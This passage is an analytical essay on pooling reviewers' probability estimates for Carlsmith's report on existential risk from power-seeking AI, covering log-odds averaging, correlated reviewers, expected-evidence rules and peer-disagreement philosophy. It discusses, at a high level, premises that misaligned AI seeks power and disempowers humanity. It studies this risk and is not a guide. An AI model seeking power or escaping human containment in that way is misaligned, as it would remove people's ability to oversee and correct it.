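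That reply works only because 99% and 1% are symmetric around 50%. If the biased coins land heads 49% and 1% of the time, the right answer is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. The objector described a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails. At 25% it is worth $5 on average, but someone who believed 9% would turn it down.

Another reader used Froolow's own results to show that the overall probability can't be 1.6%. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is over 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%. The mean of the 5,000 runs, 9.65%, is above this minimum.

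Froolow answered that the spread matters more than any average. Suppose your house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a careless electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. You should find out who did the wiring, not insure against an average risk. This is good advice for a homeowner, but differences between respondents aren't differences between possible worlds. Two people might both say 50%, one because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and the other because they think alignment will turn out to be either very easy or almost impossible. Only the second thinks that research could reveal which world we live in, and we can't tell the two apart from the survey.

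The simulation also draws each premise's probability separately, so it can combine one reviewer's answer with another's. Suppose one reviewer gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Their products are 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations that neither reviewer gave, each with a product of 9%, and lowers the mean to 25%.

The same thing happens with Carlsmith's reviewers. For the eight who gave full numbers and aren't extreme outliers, the products of each reviewer's own answers average 12.6%, but the products of answers drawn independently for each premise average only 7.8%. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high answers on nearly every premise, and random draws rarely combine so many high answers. An author should therefore multiply each reviewer's own answers first, then pool the products.

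The result also depended heavily on a few low answers. When Froolow left out the most extreme 10% of answers on each premise, as a reader had suggested, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### How many independent reviewers are twelve reviewers worth?

As the card example shows, an author can treat a review as evidence instead of as a vote. To do this with Bayes' rule, the author needs to know how likely each reviewer was to give each possible answer. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that people often haven't formed these probabilities, and they ask how well geometric averaging works as a substitute.

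Suppose you and a colleague start with the same beliefs about how biased a coin is. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together, you have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. Geometrically pooling your beliefs, though, gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg conclude that the pooled opinion points in the right direction but understates the strength of the evidence by half.

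If you had both watched the same 100 tosses, though, the second opinion would add no data and averaging would be right. Carlsmith's reviewers are closer to this case because they all read the same report, but each also brought some of their own knowledge.

A formula can express how much their errors overlap. Suppose each of n reviewers gives log-odds that differ from the right answer by an error with variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

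σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent reviewers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, twelve reviewers are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, they are worth 3.75. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so if ρ = 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would be worth less than two. Recruiting someone whose background differs from everyone else's is then more useful than recruiting ten more like those who have already answered.

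The author can't estimate ρ from the reviews, because a shared error moves every reviewer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. The log-odds of the ten reviewers other than Thorstad and Anonymous 2 have a standard deviation of about 1. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.32, giving a range of 3.7% to 14% around the pooled 7.4%. If ρ = 0.5, each reviewer's total error, including the shared part, has twice the variance observed across the reviews. The standard error then rises to about 1.05, and the range widens to between 0.7% and 47%.

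The effective number also shows how much weight the author's own opinion deserves. Suppose Carlsmith counts as one independent voice, as reliable as each of the others. His 5% has log-odds of −1.28, and the twelve reviewers average −1.89. The combined estimate is

(−1.28 + 1.85 × (−1.89)) / 2.85 ≈ −1.67

which is about 2%. Without the two lowest reviewers, the same calculation raises his estimate to about 6.5%. Treating every reviewer as fully independent changes these results only to 1.4% and 7.2%, so the decision about the two lowest reviewers again matters most.

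These figures probably give Carlsmith too much weight, because his opinion is already part of the reviewers' average if any of them moved towards his numbers.

### Why only surprise should change the estimate

Pooling also leaves out what the author expected the reviewers to say. If Carlsmith already knew that most thoughtful people worried less about AI than he did, he should have accounted for that in his 5% estimate before any reviews arrived.

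As with a crux, the author's expected future estimate must equal the present one. Suppose an author at 5% thinks there is a 20% chance that a panel will give a higher figure, and would then move to 8%. If x is the estimate after a lower verdict, then

0.05 = 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × x

and x is 4.25%. A lower verdict must reduce the estimate, but only slightly, because the author expected one. An author who would move to 8% after a high verdict and stay at 5% after a low one is being inconsistent.

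How much lower the verdict is also matters. Suppose the author's estimate is 5%, and the author gives a 20% chance to a higher verdict, 50% to a slightly lower one and 30% to a far lower one. Rising to 8%, staying at 5% and falling to 3% in those three cases satisfies the rule, since 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 5. This author can reasonably keep the same estimate after a slightly lower verdict but should cut it by two-fifths after a far lower one. Having expected disagreement is a good reason to keep the estimate only if the author expected that much disagreement.

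An author can easily decide after seeing a result that it was predictable. To avoid this, they can write down the range of totals they expect, and what they would conclude from each, before sending out the report.

In an essay after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith applies the rule to people who became much more worried about AI when they tried the new model. If they had expected AI to improve that much, they should have been worried already. In theory, he writes, nobody should be more than 50% confident that their probability of something will later double.

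An author can still sometimes predict which way an estimate will move. Carlsmith's six original answers multiply to 5.1%, and one of them is a 65% chance that the premise about timelines is true, meaning that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The product rises to 7.9% if they do and falls to zero if they don't, so he could have been 65% confident that he would become more worried. Now that this premise has probably come true, his original answers imply about 8% before he considers any review.

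### What philosophers recommend when equals disagree

Philosophers discuss the same problem for two epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Adam Elga and David Christensen both argued in 2007 that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In Christensen's example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, so neither should stay confident in their answer.

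Christensen holds that you must judge your friend's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise, you could dismiss anyone merely for disagreeing with you. The rule still lets you reject an absurd answer. If your friend says each share is $450, more than the whole bill, you have good reason to think something has gone wrong. Anonymous 2's answer on the catastrophe premise is a similar case, and is probably a misreading.

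Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, but two peers judge it badly and say 70% and 90%. Under equal weight, both should then believe 80%, even though averaging two mistakes doesn't make the result reasonable. Kelly thinks people should respond to their total evidence, which includes both the arguments and the fact that others disagree. Someone who judged the arguments correctly may then revise their estimate less than someone who misjudged them.

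Kelly's view is hard to use as advice because both people usually think they judged the arguments correctly. Carlsmith and Thorstad can each follow it without changing their minds. But it does explain why an author should read the reviews before averaging them. If a review exposes a mistake in the argument, the author should correct it fully, no matter how many other reviewers missed it.

Kenny Easwaran and colleagues argued in 2016 that agreement should often make people more confident than any of them was alone. If a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and a colleague independently says 96%, the doctor should become more than 97% confident. Their rule multiplies the odds, which gives 99.9%.

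Applied directly to a risk report, this rule can go badly wrong. Two reviewers who both say 5% would produce a combined estimate of 0.3%, because multiplying odds treats any answer below 50% as evidence against the catastrophe. That is right only if both reviewers started from 50%. If they started from 1% and different evidence raised each of them to 5%, the combined estimate should be higher than 5%:

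prior odds × (5.2)² = 0.0101 × 27.1 ≈ 0.27

Here 5.2 is the factor by which each reviewer's evidence raised the odds, and the result is a probability of about 22%. The same two answers can therefore justify 0.3% or 22%, depending on the reviewers' initial estimates. To use the rule, an author would have to ask each reviewer for an estimate both before and after they read the report.

The rule also requires the reviewers' evidence to be independent. Multiplying the odds of all twelve of Carlsmith's reviewers gives about 2 in 10²³, which nobody should believe. Averaging log-odds instead assumes that the reviewers together provide only as much evidence as one reviewer. The average is much closer to the truth when the reviewers have read the same report.

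### How Carlsmith responded to the superforecasters

Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, whose final estimate was 1%. His own estimate at the time was at least 10%. If he had treated the superforecasters as a single peer and averaged the two estimates in log-odds, his estimate would have fallen to about 3%. He gave several reasons for not doing so.

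Carlsmith said the written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much. Kelly's view allows that as a reason not to update much, but Christensen's doesn't, because it relies on Carlsmith's judgement of the arguments in dispute. Carlsmith recognised the limits of this reason. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in that weighing, and that their written reasons might not show it. If so, their numbers contain information he couldn't get by reading the arguments.

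Carlsmith's doubt about whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term questions is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on who is right about AI. The tournament results support it, since accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. But they don't show that his own long-term judgement is any better. Elga accepts that people in complicated disputes often don't regard each other as peers, because they disagree about so many related questions. That is a reason not to split the difference automatically, but it doesn't justify confidence on either side.

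Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer on the catastrophe premise, where the superforecasters gave 40% and he gave 95%, because he considered it largely a philosophical question. That seems right, but this premise explains little of the gap between their overall estimates. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first five premises gives about 0.5%, and using his 95% for the sixth barely changes the result. He would still have to explain why he disagreed with them about high-impact failures and disempowerment, which are mostly forecasting questions.

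He also said he had already allowed for other thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He admitted that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had given a higher figure, so he had to lower his estimate at least a little when they gave a lower one. But he hadn't written down a forecast of their answer. He thought afterwards that he would have expected them to be lower. That justifies a small change if he expected something like 3%, but a larger one if he expected 4% and got 1%.

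Carlsmith's largest published change went the other way. In May 2022, he added a note to the report's summary saying that his estimate had risen above 10% since he made the report public (Carlsmith 2022). He didn't say why, and Froolow looked for revised probabilities for the premises and found none.

Setting Carlsmith's answers on timelines and incentives to 100% raises his product only to 9.9%, so shorter timelines can't fully explain his higher estimate. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, given more weight to routes outside the six premises, or changed his overall estimate without revisiting the steps. Doubling his probability for either alignment difficulty or disempowerment, from 40% to 80%, would have been enough.

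The reviews don't show which way he should have updated either. Among the first ten that Open Philanthropy published, the median estimate was 2% and the mean was 16%, so moving toward the median would have lowered his estimate and moving toward the mean would have raised it.

Carlsmith's later essay suggests another possible influence. He says his gut feeling had long been more sceptical than his explicit reasoning, and that he had come to trust that feeling less on this subject. He had expected rapid progress, but was still surprised when he first used one of the latest language models. He wrote this a year after the note, so it may describe a change that had begun in 2022, but it can't show what caused the rise.

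### What to revise besides the number

Reviews can improve a report even if the author's estimate doesn't change. After METR's objections, Anthropic revised its reports without changing their main conclusions. By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security cut the risk estimate for its animal-disease laboratory in Kansas about 1,100-fold, but its reviewers didn't believe the inputs behind the new estimate.

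Definitions are often the easiest thing to fix. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares mostly ignored the definition of an APS system and used a concept of his own. He had in mind systems that can reason deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies and are more like an alien mind than an extension of a person's will. He acknowledged that this difference might explain some of the apparent disagreement. Carlsmith didn't want the second condition in the definition, because he wanted to leave open whether such systems would be aligned. Soares may therefore have been estimating something slightly different from everyone else when he gave 95% for alignment difficulty.

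Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about what counts as planning. Soares thinks that any AI able to design a working nanomachine must already be directing its reasoning towards effects in the real world, which he calls planning. Carlsmith asked whether a system might design one the way a squirrel stores nuts, by carrying out one complicated routine without being able to plan for anything else. Such a system would be useful but much less likely to seek power. A revised report could describe both kinds of system and ask reviewers for a probability for each, which would show how much of the disagreement depends on the definition of planning.

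The author may also need to change the argument's structure. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022), Lifland worries, like Soares, that listing the steps to catastrophe instead of the steps to safety biases risk estimates downwards. An author can use both framings without first deciding which is better, by having the same reviewer estimate the chance of disaster from one list and the chance of lasting safety from the other. If the answers are 10% and 60%, the remaining 30% reflects either outcomes that neither list covers or a mistake, and the author can ask the reviewer which it is.

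More evidence is most useful on a premise that divides the reviewers and that research could settle. In both Carlsmith's reviews and Froolow's survey, that premise is that AI's power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. Respondents who called themselves experts gave this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents. Froolow found that this question accounted for almost all of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and everyone else's. Evidence about whether people could contain a misaligned system would therefore help more than another argument that companies will want to build one, which respondents already considered 97% likely.

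Before paying for research, an author can ask reviewers how their answers would change under different assumptions. Carlsmith asked Soares what he would think if AGI arrived after 2070, and Soares said the odds would be much better. Carlsmith also asked how Soares's optimism would vary if AI progress were slower or a decisive advantage over the rest of the world were harder to gain. These questions take one email, and the answers show which findings would matter to a reviewer whose overall estimate is far from the author's.

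Carlsmith has kept the full report almost unchanged. According to its notes, the 2024 version only corrected a link, fixed a typo, and added links to the reviews and to a shorter version. Carlsmith prepared the shorter version, which is less than half as long, for *Essays on Longtermism*, a book that Thorstad, his most optimistic reviewer, helped to edit. One advantage of leaving the premises alone is that the published reviews still refer to the same claims. An author who rewrites a premise should keep the old wording available and ask at least some of the reviewers to respond to the new one.

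The revised report should also give the author's estimates from before and after reading the reviews, and say which premises changed. Otherwise, a reader who averages the author's final figure with the reviewers' may count the reviewers' views twice. Carlsmith published his 5% with a probability for each premise, so readers can easily combine it with the reviewers' estimates. It is harder to do this with his "above 10%", because readers can't tell whether it reflects new evidence, the reviews or a change of mind about one step.
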